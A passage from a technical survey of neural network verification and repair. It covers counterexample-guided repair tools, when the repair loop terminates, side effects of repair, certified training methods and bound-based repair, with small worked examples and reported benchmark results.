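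The same calculation can also give a linear upper bound on the margin, which proves a violation wherever it is negative. For network B, this bound is x + 0.7, so every x below −0.7 fails. For network A, a slope of 0 gives the bound 0.7 + 0.5x, which never falls below 0.2. The triangle relaxation's lower bound could not distinguish the two networks, but the upper bound reveals the fault in B. CROWN-type methods can therefore prove that a network is faulty, and even identify a whole region of failing inputs, if the relaxation is tight enough and the user computes upper bounds as well as lower ones.

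*Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) extends PREMAP to convolutional networks, which the original could not handle well because they have so many ReLUs. One of the tests examines how a classifier responds when a patch with any pattern of colours covers part of an image. The new version, PREMAP2, was at least ten times faster than the original on control tasks and finished three times as many of the non-trivial patch problems within the time limit.

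The user can stop the method at any point and keep a valid partial map. Every input in the proved part is guaranteed to be safe, but the method estimates the size of that part by random sampling and can attach a confidence interval. In a result such as "the network is safe on about 85% of this set", the 85% is therefore a statistical estimate.

Counting or measuring the unsafe inputs exactly is at least as hard as verification, because a count of zero would prove the network safe. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (2023) therefore gives guarantees that hold with high probability. It lists safe regions and suggests, as future work, listing unsafe ones as targets for patching or retraining. A small share of unsafe inputs is reassuring when inputs arrive at random, but much less so when an attacker can choose them.

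### Which inputs matter

On large image classifiers, an engineer can ask the narrower question of which pixels could change the classification. **Verified explanations** test this by letting some input features vary while fixing the rest. The older definition of these explanations assumes that the verifier always reaches a decision. In practice, the verifier often times out, and the standard procedure then counts the feature being tested as important.

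De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, separate the timeouts from the real findings. They sort features into those that the verifier has proved irrelevant, those for which it has found an input that changes the answer, and those still undecided. Their small example is a tumour classifier with nine inputs, each of which may change by up to 0.6:

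1. The verifier proves that inputs 1 to 5 can vary together without changing the answer.
2. When input 6 varies as well, it finds a counterexample. Input 6 matters, so the procedure fixes it from then on.
3. When input 7 varies, the verifier times out. The standard procedure would also fix input 7, but the new one marks it as undecided and lets it keep varying.
4. The verifier then finds counterexamples for inputs 8 and 9.

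The standard procedure returns inputs 6, 7 and 9 as its explanation, although it has a counterexample only for input 6. The new procedure has counterexamples for inputs 6, 8 and 9 and lists input 7 separately as undecided.

The label "irrelevant" means that an input does not matter while particular other inputs stay fixed. The standard procedure had proved input 8 irrelevant, and the new one found that it matters. Both results are correct, because input 7 was fixed in the first test and free to vary in the second.

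De Palma and colleagues also applied the method to a handwritten-digit classifier with about 230,000 ReLUs. The standard explanation covered so much of the image that it was hardly informative. The new explanation picked out a small group of pixels with actual counterexamples, and these pointed to a recognisable change from one digit to another.

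## How repair uses a counterexample

Repairing a network means changing its parameters (the weights and constants that training set) until it meets the specification, at the lowest possible cost. Boetius and colleagues write this as an optimisation problem. If θ stands for the parameters and J(θ) for the cost of choosing them, the task is to

minimise J(θ) subject to m(N_θ(x)) ≥ 0 for every x ∈ X.

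The quantity to minimize can be the error on the training data or the distance between the new parameters and the old ones. The problem is hard because there is one constraint for each allowed input x, so usually infinitely many, and checking whether a single candidate θ meets them all is already a full verification problem.

A counterexample picks out one constraint that the current network breaks. With a limit of 5 on y₁, the small two-input network fails at (1, −1), where z₁ = 0, z₂ = 2 and y₁ = z₁ + 3z₂ = 6. That one input gives an engineer:

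- a place to act, because the output has to change at (1, −1) and can stay as it is in most of the square
- the size of the violation, which is 1
- a gradient, because lowering the weight 3 by 0.1 lowers y₁ by 0.2 there
- a trace of the computation, which clears z₁ (it is zero) and z₄ (it has no effect on y₁) and leaves z₂ and z₃ as suspects
- a regression test to rerun after every later change

Lowering the weight from 3 to 2.5 reduces y₁ to 5 at this input. Rechecking the on/off cases shows that y₁ now does not exceed 5 anywhere on the square, so the repair is complete.

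### When the only answer is "not certified"

A refusal supplies none of these things. On the safe network A, for example, the real margin at the triangle relaxation's worst point is 0.2, so there is no violation. A repair method that penalises negative margins would compute a penalty of zero and change nothing.

*Towards Repairing Neural Networks Correctly* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2020) relies on DeepPoly, which can prove that a property holds but can't disprove it. When DeepPoly fails on a set of inputs, the method splits the set in two and tries each half. Once it can't split any further, it generates a counterexample, uses the gradient there to find the unit most responsible, and adjusts that unit's output. The published algorithm has no instruction for a piece where the proof fails and no counterexample is found.

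When a verifier cannot prove that a network meets its specification, it still produces a bound, and a repair method can change the weights to raise that bound instead of using a counterexample. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) uses proved bounds this way to make classifiers fairer.

Learning theory has a precise version of the difference between the two kinds of answer. In 1988, the computer scientist Dana Angluin studied learners that propose a function and ask a teacher whether it is correct. One kind of teacher answers "yes" or gives an input on which the proposal is wrong, while a more restricted kind answers only "yes" or "no".

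The difference is easy to prove for functions of ten bits that output 1 on at most one input and 0 on the rest. There are 1,025 of these, one for each of the 1,024 inputs plus the function that is always 0. A learner who receives counterexamples can start by proposing the always-0 function. If that is wrong, the only possible counterexample is the input where the right function outputs 1, so one question is enough to identify the function. A learner who hears only "no" rules out one function per question and may need 1,024 questions. For n bits, the first learner still needs one question, while the second may need 2ⁿ.

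This applies to repair only in part. Many different networks can satisfy a specification, so repair doesn't have to find one particular network. An engineer can also run a verifier on part of the input set. If the learner could ask whether the always-0 function is right on half of the inputs, then on half of what remains, and so on, ten yes-or-no answers would locate the mistake. Similarly, an engineer could find a small failing region by repeatedly splitting the input set, even if a complete verifier reported only "holds" or "fails".

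A verifier's failure to prove a network safe is less informative than a "no" in Angluin's query learning, because the verifier can also fail to prove that a correct network is safe. In that case, splitting only locates where the proof is weakest.

### The counterexample-guided loop

Most repair methods that use counterexamples alternate between finding violations and removing them:

1. Choose the cheapest parameters that give a margin of zero or more on every counterexample found so far.
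2. Run a verifier on the resulting network. If it issues a certificate, stop.
3. Otherwise, add the verifier's counterexample to the list and go back to step 1.

The loop replaces infinitely many constraints with a short list. Boetius and colleagues prove that if it stops, it has solved the original problem. The certificate shows that the parameters satisfy every constraint. They also minimize the objective among all parameters that satisfy the listed constraints, and adding the remaining constraints can't make a lower value possible. In practice, step 1 usually means retraining, which finds a local optimum at best, so the certificate is more reliable than the claim that the parameters are optimal.

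The gradient search described earlier found the counterexample (1, −0.8) on the small network. At this input, y₁ = 0.2 + 1.8w, where w is the weight that started at 3. The smallest change that corrects the output there lowers w to 2⅔. But y₁ is then 5⅓ at (1, −1), so the network still fails. A second round, with (1, −1) added to the list of counterexamples, lowers w to 2.5, and the loop ends. Starting from (1, −1), the worst counterexample, would have taken only one round.

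### Retraining with a penalty

One way to remove a violation is to train the network a little more with an extra penalty. Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues (2021), in *SpecRepair*, add this term to the training loss for each counterexample:

μ × max(0, −margin).

The factor μ starts at 1 and doubles after each round of training that fails to remove the counterexample. The method needs the original training data or, if that is unavailable, a sample of the original network's outputs. It doesn't need the correct answer for the failing input, because the penalty depends only on the margin. Ordinary retraining on counterexamples needs those answers, which can take extra work to collect, according to *Repairing Neural Networks for Safety in Robotic Systems using Predictive Models* (2024).

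Retraining alone doesn't guarantee that a network meets its specification, so SpecRepair finishes by checking the network with the ERAN verifier. During repair it searches for violations with a faster falsifier, and it typically needs the verifier only once. On 36 ACAS Xu problems, it produced 28 certified networks. Six attempts exceeded the three-hour limit, and two ended when ERAN returned "unknown". In those two, the falsifier could find no more violations either, so SpecRepair had no counterexamples with which to continue the repair.

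The success rate looks less impressive given that all 28 successes were on property 2, whose violations had turned out to be acceptable behaviour. On property 8, where the fault was real, SpecRepair timed out, and none of the three other tools compared repaired the network either.

### Solving for the new weights

*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) presents PRDNN, a tool that calculates the new weights directly. It takes a list of failing inputs, with a range of acceptable outputs for each, and finds the smallest change to one layer that brings every output into its range. It doesn't need the training data.

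Finding the smallest weight change that corrects a counterexample is NP-hard for an ordinary ReLU network, even if only one layer can change. Each weight affects both the values that units pass on and which units are on, so changing it can switch the output to a different linear formula. PRDNN separates these effects by keeping two copies of the network. One copy keeps the old weights and determines which units are on, while the other uses the new weights to compute the output with those on/off states. For any fixed input, the output is then a linear function of the changes to a single layer, so a linear program can find the smallest change.

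In one of Sotoudeh and Thakur's examples, the network outputs −0.5 when it should output a value between −1 and −0.8. Changing one particular weight by Δ makes the output −0.5 − 0.5Δ, so the smallest change to that weight that brings the output into that range is 0.6.

PRDNN can also correct infinitely many inputs at once, such as every image on the line between a clear picture of a digit and a foggy version of it. The network is linear on each of a series of pieces of this line, so correcting the ends of each piece corrects everything between them. This becomes impractical as the number of dimensions in the region grows. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues report that PRDNN supports only two-dimensional regions for networks the size of ACAS Xu, whose properties involve five-dimensional regions.

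Fu and Li (2021), in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, leave the old weights alone and add a patch. Their method, REASSURE, has three steps:

1. Record which units are on at the failing input. This determines the whole surrounding region in which the network is linear.
2. Use a linear program to find the smallest linear correction that makes the entire region satisfy the specification.
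3. Add a small network that applies the correction inside the region and fades it out quickly outside.

In Fu and Li's example, the output must not exceed 2 on a square, but it is 2.6 at (0.9, 0.9). The patch subtracts ½x₁ + ½x₂ throughout the linear region, which lowers the output at that point to 1.7. It also changes correct outputs in the same region, such as the one at (0.5, 0.5), which drops from 1 to 0.5 and is still allowed.

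REASSURE can always find a patch for a given failing input. If the correction fades out steeply enough, it leaves regions that don't touch the patched one exactly as they were, and never makes a correct neighbouring region incorrect. These guarantees are strong but cover only the regions that somebody has found. Mosaic, the mapping method from the previous section, found thousands of failing regions in each faulty network, and REASSURE would need a patch for every one. In Fu and Li's own aircraft test, 87 patches added about 5,700 parameters, an average of 66 each, to a network that started with about 3,000.

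### Locating the responsible units

An engineer may have a collection of misclassified inputs but no formal specification. In *NNrepair*, Usman, Gopinath and colleagues (2021) look for the units and weights that caused the errors, much as a programmer looks for the faulty line in a program.

One repair tool first learns which on/off patterns of units in a layer go with each correct label. *Prophecy* (2025) describes the software that extracts these patterns. For a misclassified input, the tool flags the units whose state differs from the pattern for the right label. It then scores each weight feeding a flagged unit by multiplying the weight by the value arriving through it, averaging the absolute value of the product over the failing inputs, and subtracting the same average over the passing ones. A constraint solver then looks for small changes to the highest-scoring weights that correct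 the failing inputs and preserve the passing ones.

In a small example, one second-layer unit is off and the other is on for correctly classified inputs of class 0. Both are on for the misclassified input (1.5, 2). Changing one weight from −1.5 to −1.9 turns the first unit off and corrects the label. This approach doesn't work for another misclassified input, (0.6, 1), because that input has the same on/off pattern as a correctly classified neighbour. Usman and colleagues correct that input's label by changing a weight in the last layer instead.

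The tool raised accuracy by up to 45.56 percentage points on data that an attacker had poisoned, but improved overall accuracy on ordinary data by only 0.20 points. The learned patterns hold on the inputs the tool observed, so they are not a certificate.

All four tools need at least one failing input:

| Tool | Input it needs | What it changes | What it guarantees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SpecRepair | counterexamples, a margin, and training data or sampled outputs | any of the weights | the whole specification, if the final verification succeeds |
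| PRDNN | failing points or low-dimensional regions, with acceptable outputs | one layer | correct outputs on those points or regions, with the smallest change to that layer |
| REASSURE | failing inputs, with acceptable outputs | adds a patch for each linear region | correct outputs throughout the patched regions |
| NNrepair | labelled failing and passing inputs | a few weights in one layer | nothing for new inputs |

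### When the loop is sure to end

A repair loop could in principle keep finding new counterexamples forever. Boetius and colleagues examine when this can happen, and their results depend on the model, the allowed inputs, and whether the verifier returns the worst counterexample (the one with the lowest margin) or just the first it finds.

| Model | Allowed inputs | Counterexample returned | Does the loop always end? |
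| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear models, with a linear specification | a bounded region with flat sides | the worst | yes |
| One ReLU or sigmoid unit, with a linear specification | a box | the worst, taken at a corner | yes |
| Neural network | bounded | the worst | unknown |
| Neural network | unbounded | the worst | no |
| Any model, even a linear one | any | any | no |

For linear models, the repair loop must eventually stop. A linear function over a region with flat sides has its lowest value at a corner, and there are finitely many corners, so the verifier must eventually return one that is already on the list. The current parameters satisfy the constraint there, so the smallest margin is zero or more and the loop stops. A single ReLU or sigmoid unit isn't linear, but its output only rises or only falls as one input increases, so some corner is again among the worst points.

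With unbounded inputs, the repair loop can keep moving away from the solution. In one example, the margin is ReLU(θ − x) + ReLU(−θ) − 1 for every real number x, and the objective to minimize is ReLU(−θ). The best solution is θ = −1, where the objective is 1. But the objective is 0 for any positive θ, so the loop starts with a positive value. Every x from θ upwards is then a counterexample, and the loop can remove it and keep the objective at 0 by raising θ to at least x + 1. The next counterexample is larger, so x and θ both grow without limit, and θ moves further from −1.

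Practical specifications nearly always have bounded inputs, and it is not known whether the repair loop always ends in that case. The worst point of a neural network can be anywhere inside the allowed set and can move when the weights change, so the argument about corners doesn't apply. The runaway example doesn't apply either, because bounded inputs keep the counterexamples from moving away indefinitely. *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (2024) still describes the result as safe if the loop ends, but gives no general guarantee that it will. Nobody appears to have published a proof for bounded inputs since.

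### A real counterexample can be too weak

The last row of the table is based on a very simple model. Its output is θ − x, where the input x ranges from 0 to 1, and the output must never be negative. Repair minimizes |θ|, so the best solution is θ = 1.

The loop starts at θ = 0, where the repair objective is lowest. The worst counterexample is x = 1, where the margin is −1. Removing it requires θ = 1, which satisfies the specification everywhere, so the loop ends after one repair.

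Now suppose the verifier stops at the first counterexample it finds, which is x = 1/6. The minimal repair is θ = 1/6. The verifier then returns x = 1/4, 3/10, 1/3 and so on, with x = ½ − 1/(N + 2) in round N. Each of these is a genuine counterexample when the verifier returns it, and each minimal repair removes it. But θ approaches ½ and never passes it, although it needs to reach 1.

A counterexample isn't always enough for repair to succeed. It shows that the network violates its specification at one input, but it may give very little information about how much the network has to change.

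A small safety buffer prevents this particular failure. If the repair must bring the margin at each counterexample up to 0.01 instead of zero, θ ends up at least 0.01 above every x on the list. The next counterexample must be larger than θ, so the loop lasts at most about 100 rounds.

The same reasoning extends to neural networks with bounded inputs if one limit on how fast the margin can change holds for every network the loop produces. Each new counterexample must then lie at least a fixed distance from all earlier ones, and a bounded set can contain only finitely many such points, so the loop must end. Retraining doesn't enforce such a limit, so the argument doesn't guarantee that existing tools will finish. It may help explain why they behave well, since Boetius and colleagues used a buffer of 0.0001 in their experiments.

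### What happened with arbitrary counterexamples

Those experiments compared verifiers that return the worst counterexample with verifiers that stop at the first one they find. Boetius and colleagues modified ERAN to do both, and used SpecRepair's retraining to remove the violations. They also tried starting with BIM, a PGD-type gradient attack, and calling the verifier only when BIM found no more counterexamples.

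The repair problems came from four sources: ACAS Xu property 2, robustness around groups of 25 handwritten digits, a network that predicts whether two particles collide, and small networks that look up positions in a database. The table shows the share of problems that each approach solved within the time limit. The limit was three hours for problems from the first two sources and one hour for the others.

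| Networks | Problems | Worst counterexample | First counterexample | BIM, then first counterexample |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACAS Xu | 34 | 82.5% | 100% | not reported |
| Handwritten digits | 50 | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Particle collisions | 100 | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Database lookup | 50 | 92% | 92% | 94% |

The theoretically weaker approach did at least as well on every set. Using the worst counterexample often meant fewer rounds of repair, but finding it took so much longer that the total time was usually higher on the two larger kinds of network. Every failure occurred because the run hit the time limit or retraining couldn't remove a known violation. Boetius and colleagues saw no run with an unusually large number of rounds, which would have suggested a non-terminating loop. Accuracy after repair was almost the same for all the approaches.

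BIM searches for counterexamples by following a gradient from a few starting points. On the digit network, it found them about ten times faster than the verifier, and using it gave the fastest repair in 70% of cases. On ACAS Xu, BIM generally found no counterexamples, although all 34 networks violated the property. SpecAttack, a falsifier that searches the whole input range, found them about ten times faster than the verifier, and repair succeeded in every case.

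These results are encouraging for small networks and modest specifications. However, Boetius and colleagues say that a guarantee for 25 training images has no practical relevance. They chose that size to make repeated experiments feasible.

Boetius and colleagues also repaired the database system's single-input linear models without using counterexamples. For these models, the worst point is always at one end of an interval, so they could write down every relevant constraint in advance and solve the repair problem at once. Under a strict error limit, this repaired 72% of the models, compared with 58% for SpecRepair and 30% for an earlier tool, Ouroboros. The direct method is exact, so no linear model could have met the specification in the other 28% of cases, and the counterexample loop had missed some possible repairs.

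### How hard repair is

Verification means deciding whether a condition holds for every input. Repair means deciding whether some choice of parameters makes the condition hold for every input, and this additional existential quantifier puts repair in a different complexity class. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) analyses a version in which at most k parameters may change.

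If the new parameters must come from a finite grid, such as the numbers a fixed storage format can represent, repair belongs to Σ₂ᵖ, the class of problems a computer could solve quickly if it could guess a solution and check it with a perfect verifier. If the parameters can be any real numbers, repair belongs to ∃∀ℝ, a similar class for statements about real numbers and polynomials. Repair involves polynomials because it multiplies unknown weights by unknown unit values, whereas in verification the weights are fixed.

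Both results are upper bounds on the difficulty of repair. Wurm conjectures, but hasn't proved, that repair is as hard as any problem in these classes. If this holds for the grid version, no counterexample-guided loop can always finish in a polynomial number of rounds, unless complexity theorists are wrong about how these classes relate. The conjecture is plausible because Wurm proves the corresponding result for detecting hidden triggers in a network.

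Wurm notes that repair tools usually search over continuous weights and then round the result, which changes the problem being solved. An engineer should therefore verify the rounded network as well, since the certificate may apply only to the weights before rounding.

### Side effects elsewhere in the input space

A repair that satisfies its specification can still damage the network's other behaviour. In the two-input network, only a small corner of the square violated the limit of 5. Lowering the weight from 3 to 2.5 fixes that corner but changes y₁ wherever z₂ is on, which is half the square. At (1, 0), for example, y₁ drops from 4 to 3.5.

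Minimising the change to the weights doesn't prevent this. Fu and Li examined versions of a digit classifier that another team had repaired with a method designed to make the smallest possible change to the last layer. The repairs were meant to change the labels the classifier gave to a few planted images. Its accuracy on ordinary digits fell from 96.8% before the repair to 87.5% after correcting one image, 57.1% after five and 6.7% after 25. REASSURE made the same corrections with no loss of accuracy.

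Fu and Li also tested PRDNN on a simplified aircraft network that violated a property about intruders approaching from the left. They checked the repaired network on the mirror-image property, for intruders from the right, where 79 linear regions had been correct before the repair. PRDNN made 4% to 8% of these regions incorrect in three of the four runs, and overall accuracy fell from 97.9% to between 83% and 90%. REASSURE, Fu and Li's own method, made none of the regions incorrect. They ran this comparison to promote REASSURE, but the gap is large enough to be hard to dismiss.

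The opposite risk is that a very local repair doesn't improve the network's results on other inputs. When Fu and Li used REASSURE to correct 100 misclassified digits from a test set of 10,000, accuracy on that set rose from 98.0% to 99.0%, a gain equal to the 100 corrected images. Fine-tuning the network on the same 100 images reduced accuracy to 81.9%, while retraining with the original data also gave 99.0%.

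Retraining can also lower a network's accuracy, and the loss tends to grow with the number of corrections. When Bauer-Marquart and colleagues made a digit classifier robust around one image at a time, its accuracy fell from 97.8% to a median of 96.0%. When they repaired it for ten images at once, the median was 93.1%.

Their ACAS Xu results were much better on average, with the repaired networks giving the same advisory as the originals on 99.5% of sampled inputs. But one of the 28 certified networks matched its original on only 14.5%. When Boetius and colleagues later repaired the same network using the verifier's first counterexamples, agreement was 99.5%. Both repairs changed the scores by about the same small amount on average, so the advisories probably flipped where two scores were nearly tied.

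The choice of layer also matters. *DeepProv* (2025) reports repairs to single layers of a digit classifier. Changing the first layer raised accuracy under a PGD attack from 3.5% to 65.8%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell only from 97.7% to 97.6%. Changing the second layer raised accuracy under attack only to 4.4% and lowered accuracy on ordinary images to 94.1%.

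## Repair without a counterexample

The repair tools described so far change a network because its margin is negative at a known input. Other methods use the verifier's bound, which gradient descent can raise because it depends on the network's weights. Once the bound reaches zero, the network has a certificate, whether or not anyone has found a violation.

Repair can therefore go ahead without a counterexample. But a negative bound may come from a fault in the network or from a loose proof, and these methods change the network in either case.

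### Training on the bound

**Certified training** builds the bound into the training loss. Take an image with the correct label y. For every other label i, let bᵢ be the interval bound on y's score minus i's score over the whole neighbourhood of the image. The loss for interval bound propagation, as Melis and colleagues define it, is then

L = log(1 + Σᵢ exp(−bᵢ)).

This is the standard classification loss, with bounds in place of the real differences between scores. No bound exceeds the real difference, so L is never lower than the loss at the worst input in the neighbourhood. With only one other label, L is 0.85 for a bound of −0.3, 0.69 for a bound of 0 and 0.13 for a bound of 2. Because L keeps falling as the bound rises above 0, training keeps raising the bound even after the image has a certificate.

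Training to raise the interval bound doesn't require a failing input. Network A, the safe network from earlier, is an example. Its output, ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 0.8, is 0.2 for every allowed x, but its interval lower bound is −1.8. Changing the second term from −ReLU(x) to −0.9 × ReLU(x) raises the bound to −1.7, so a training step would move the weights in that direction. A penalty on counterexamples would be zero because the network has none, so it would leave the weights unchanged.

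Training on intervals lowers accuracy. Larger weights make the intervals wider, so minimising the loss tends to keep the weights small, which restricts what the network can learn. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos explain that the original version of the method, from 2019, introduced the bound gradually. Its loss was κ times the ordinary loss plus (1 − κ) times L. Over hundreds of passes through the data, κ fell from 1 to 0 while the neighbourhood grew to its full size.

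A verifier with tighter bounds doesn't necessarily give a better training signal. Linear relaxations overstate the worst case less than plain intervals do, but training with them has consistently given worse results. Melis and colleagues cite one explanation, that tighter relaxations make the loss discontinuous and harder to minimise.

The best current methods combine intervals with attacks. MTL-IBP, described earlier, adds the two losses. SABR runs a PGD attack, then propagates intervals from a small box around the point it found instead of from the whole neighbourhood. AD-CERT, which Melis and colleagues propose, uses a second network, the teacher, already trained against attacks. One part of AD-CERT's loss is L, and the other compares the new network's class probabilities on an attacked image with the teacher's on the clean image. In the same set-up, AD-CERT certified up to 5.40 percentage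 points more images than a method that copies the teacher's internal features.

These attacks don't have to succeed, because the worst point they find provides a gradient even if the network labels it correctly. However, the combined loss is no longer a guaranteed upper bound on the worst-case loss, so a verifier has to certify the network after training.

Training for certificates still lowers ordinary accuracy substantially. On CIFAR-10, AD-CERT certifies about two thirds of the images against changes of up to 2/255, but its accuracy is roughly 12 points lower than with ordinary training. Against changes of up to 8/255, it certifies only about a third, and its accuracy is 37 points lower.

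Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos argue that a single pair of ordinary and certified accuracy figures can't describe a method fairly, because its settings trade one against the other. They tuned each method across the whole range of trade-offs and often beat its published results. After this tuning, recent progress looked much smaller than the original papers had suggested, especially for larger input changes. SABR was generally the best choice for high ordinary accuracy, and MTL-IBP for high certified accuracy.

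Certified training of this kind usually produces a new network from scratch. A repair method has to start from the existing network's weights and preserve most of its behavior.

### Splitting the inputs while training

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *ART*, apply the idea to specifications that cover a whole region of inputs, such as those for ACAS Xu. ART stands for abstraction refinement-guided training. It changes the weights and tightens the proof at the same time:

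1. Cover the allowed inputs with boxes.
2. For each box, use DeepPoly to bound the network's outputs, and compute how far the worst output within those bounds is from an acceptable one. This distance is the box's correctness loss.
3. If every box has a loss of zero and the accuracy is acceptable, stop. The network has a certificate.
4. Otherwise, take a gradient step that lowers the total correctness loss and the ordinary training loss together.
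5. Cut the boxes with the largest correctness losses in half (up to 200 of them at a time) and go back to step 2.

A small example in the paper shows why the splitting matters. A network receives an object's speed and direction from a car's radar and scores two actions, "report" and "ignore". When the object is in front of the car and not moving away, "report" must score higher. Interval analysis of the whole region bounds the lead of "ignore" at 11.875, but the largest lead that any real input produces is 6.375. Nearly half of the loss therefore comes from the approximation, so a gradient step would partly correct an error that doesn't exist. Splitting each input's range in half lowers the largest bound to 9.125. ART produced a certified network after 11 rounds, using 76 boxes.

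*Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis* argues that certified training in general has a related problem. Approximation errors accumulate from layer to layer, so over a large input region the loss can become a poor guide for training and greatly reduce accuracy. The paper's method instead computes the failing regions exactly and trains on their corners, which again requires failing inputs. ART keeps the approximation but applies it to smaller and smaller regions.

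Lin and colleagues tested ART on the 45 ACAS Xu networks, counting 36 as faulty and nine as safe. They had no access to the original training data, so they labelled 10,000 random inputs with each original network's advisories and trained on those. "Accuracy" in their results therefore means agreement with the original network on another 5,000 random inputs.

| Original networks | Splitting | Certified | Mean agreement | Lowest agreement |
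| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 36 faulty | yes | 100% | 96.10% | 90.38% |
| 36 faulty | no | 94.44% | 94.45% | 87.88% |
| 9 safe | yes | 100% | 96.25% | 93.82% |
| 9 safe | no | 88.89% | 94.29% | 86.32% |

Splitting improved both the guarantee and the agreement, and increased average training time per network from 58 to 69 seconds. Splitting mattered more on a second task, a network that predicts whether two vehicles will collide, with 500 robustness properties. An existing network satisfied 328 of them with 99.87% accuracy. ART certified 481 with 96.83% accuracy, but without splitting it certified only 420 and accuracy fell to 86.3%. ART never reached a loss of zero on this task, and the final network may or may not violate the 19 properties that ART did not certify.

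### Solving for weights that work on a whole region

Ma and colleagues repair classifiers that treat similar people differently. Their specification, individual fairness, takes a person x and all the variants of x that differ only in a protected attribute such as gender, race or age. The network must put all of them in the same class. The paper's method, ProF, has two stages:

1. Use bounds to find the range of each value in the last hidden layer over all variants of x. Take 200 gradient steps that narrow these ranges while keeping the ordinary loss low on a small sample of training data.
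2. Solve for the smallest change to the last layer that keeps the output on one side of zero for every variant.

The second stage is hard to solve directly because its constraint must hold at every point of a region and multiplies unknown weights by unknown hidden values. Ma and colleagues get around this with linear programming duality. Every linear minimisation has a matching maximisation with the same best value, and any permitted solution of the maximisation gives a valid lower bound for the minimisation. The solver can therefore search for the new weights and a proof of their bound together, without multiplying unknowns. A yes-or-no variable for each person lets the solver choose which class the whole group should get.

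A solution always exists, because a network that gives everyone the same answer is perfectly fair. Minimising the change to the weights stops the solver from producing such a useless network unless the bounds require it.

Looser bounds force larger changes, as another of the paper's examples shows. The hidden values are h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + 6x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − 6x₂), and the output is 1 − 0.1h₁ − 0.1h₂. The protected attribute x₁ ranges from 0 to 8, and x₂ from −1 to 1. The output is 1 at (0, 0) but −0.6 at (8, 1), so the network is unfair. The smallest repair keeps the output at zero or more everywhere, and its size depends on the proof's upper bound on h₁ + h₂.

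| Description of the hidden values | Largest h₁ + h₂ | Change to each of the two weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate intervals | 28 | 0.064 |
| Linear bounds (used by ProF) | 19.6 | 0.049 |
| Exact set | 16 | 0.0375 |

With separate intervals, more than 40% of the change serves only the proof. Even with the linear bounds, nearly a quarter of it does.

Ma and colleagues tested ProF on nine combinations of dataset and protected attribute, using data on income, credit, bank marketing and reoffending. For each combination, they picked 100 people at random from the training data, without first checking whether the network treated them unfairly. On average, it treated only about nine of the 100 unfairly. They compared ProF with several methods, including GRFT, which trains on known pairs of similar people who get different answers. Such a pair is a counterexample to individual fairness, so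 the comparison with GRFT directly tests repair without counterexamples against repair with them.

| Average over nine repairs | Before | GRFT | ProF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unfair cases among the 100 people | 9.22% | 2.78% | 0% |
| Unfair cases in the full dataset | 10.56% | 3.02% | 0.43% |
| Accuracy lost, in percentage points | | 3.32 | 2.27 |
| Time | | about 1 second | 18 seconds |

ProF did better on everything except time, though its proof covers only the 100 people and their variants. Most of GRFT's remaining failures concerned age. In the reoffending data, after repair with GRFT, 16% of the 100 people were still treated unfairly because of their age, and none because of their gender. Age has many more values than gender, so this fits Ma and colleagues' explanation that a few pairs can't represent a whole set. But there are few enough ages to check them all, so a more thorough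 counterexample method could have closed much of the gap.

Majd, Clark and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Robot Learning in Assistive Devices through Neural Network Repair*, also solve for the weights of one layer, but from individual points. Their network sets the ankle angle of a powered lower-leg prosthesis. The solver keeps its output within safety limits on 150 sampled inputs, and the theorem covers only those inputs. They had to check other inputs by testing the repaired network on 2,000 more samples and having a person walk on the device for ten minutes. ProF's theorem covers every point in each region.

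### Safe and provable are different aims

Repair from bounds can change a network that is already safe. The triangle relaxation gives both the safe network A and the faulty network B a bound of −0.3, so adding 0.3 to the output lets both pass.

Network B needed this change, but network A was already safe, and its output rose from 0.2 to 0.5 only to make the proof succeed. With plain intervals, the safe network A would need a correction of 1.8, six times the 0.3 that the faulty network B would still need.

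The repair mixes two aims. One is to make the network **safe**, which means raising its true smallest margin to zero or more. The other is to make it **provable**, which means raising the computed lower bound on that margin to zero or more. A provable network is always safe, but a given method may fail to prove that a safe network is safe.

ART's results on the nine safe ACAS Xu networks come closest to measuring this side effect. These networks needed no repair, but after retraining they gave a different advisory on 3.75% of inputs. The 36 faulty networks changed on almost the same share, 3.9%, so removing violations probably accounts for little of the change in either group. Some of the change may come from retraining on only 10,000 sampled inputs, so we can't attribute all of it to the proof.

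Making the change anyway can be reasonable. An engineer who has only the bound can't tell network A from network B, and adding 0.3 makes the output safe in either case. A provable network is also quicker to verify again under a new specification.

But the change can make the network violate another requirement. If network A also had to keep its output at 0.4 or below, it would have met both requirements before the repair and would fail the second one afterwards. The repair also doesn't show whether the old network was ever faulty. That matters if the old version has been in service and somebody has to decide whether its past decisions need checking.

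A network can sometimes be made provable without changing its behaviour. Network A, for example, would also pass if it were rewritten as a constant. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) cites a related general result that networks certifiable with intervals are universal approximators, meaning they can approximate any continuous function as closely as you like. It also cites proofs that robustness certified with intervals has fundamental limits. Even where a suitable network exists, training has to find it, and the accuracy figures for CIFAR-10 suggest that current methods often don't.

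### Leaving the weights alone

**Tightening the proof** is the natural first response when a serious attack has found no violation. Splitting network A's input range at x = 0 certifies the network without changing any output. *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (2019) instead merges neurons to make a smaller network, verifies that, and splits some of the merged neurons again after a spurious counterexample. In most of the paper's tests, the verifier Marabou did significantly better with this method than without it. The merging and splitting change only a temporary copy, not the network in service.

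Tightening the verifier's bounds is especially attractive for a network that has already passed expensive tests, because changing the weights would mean repeating them. However, the proof may not finish in the time available, and if the network violates its specification, no amount of tightening will produce a certificate.

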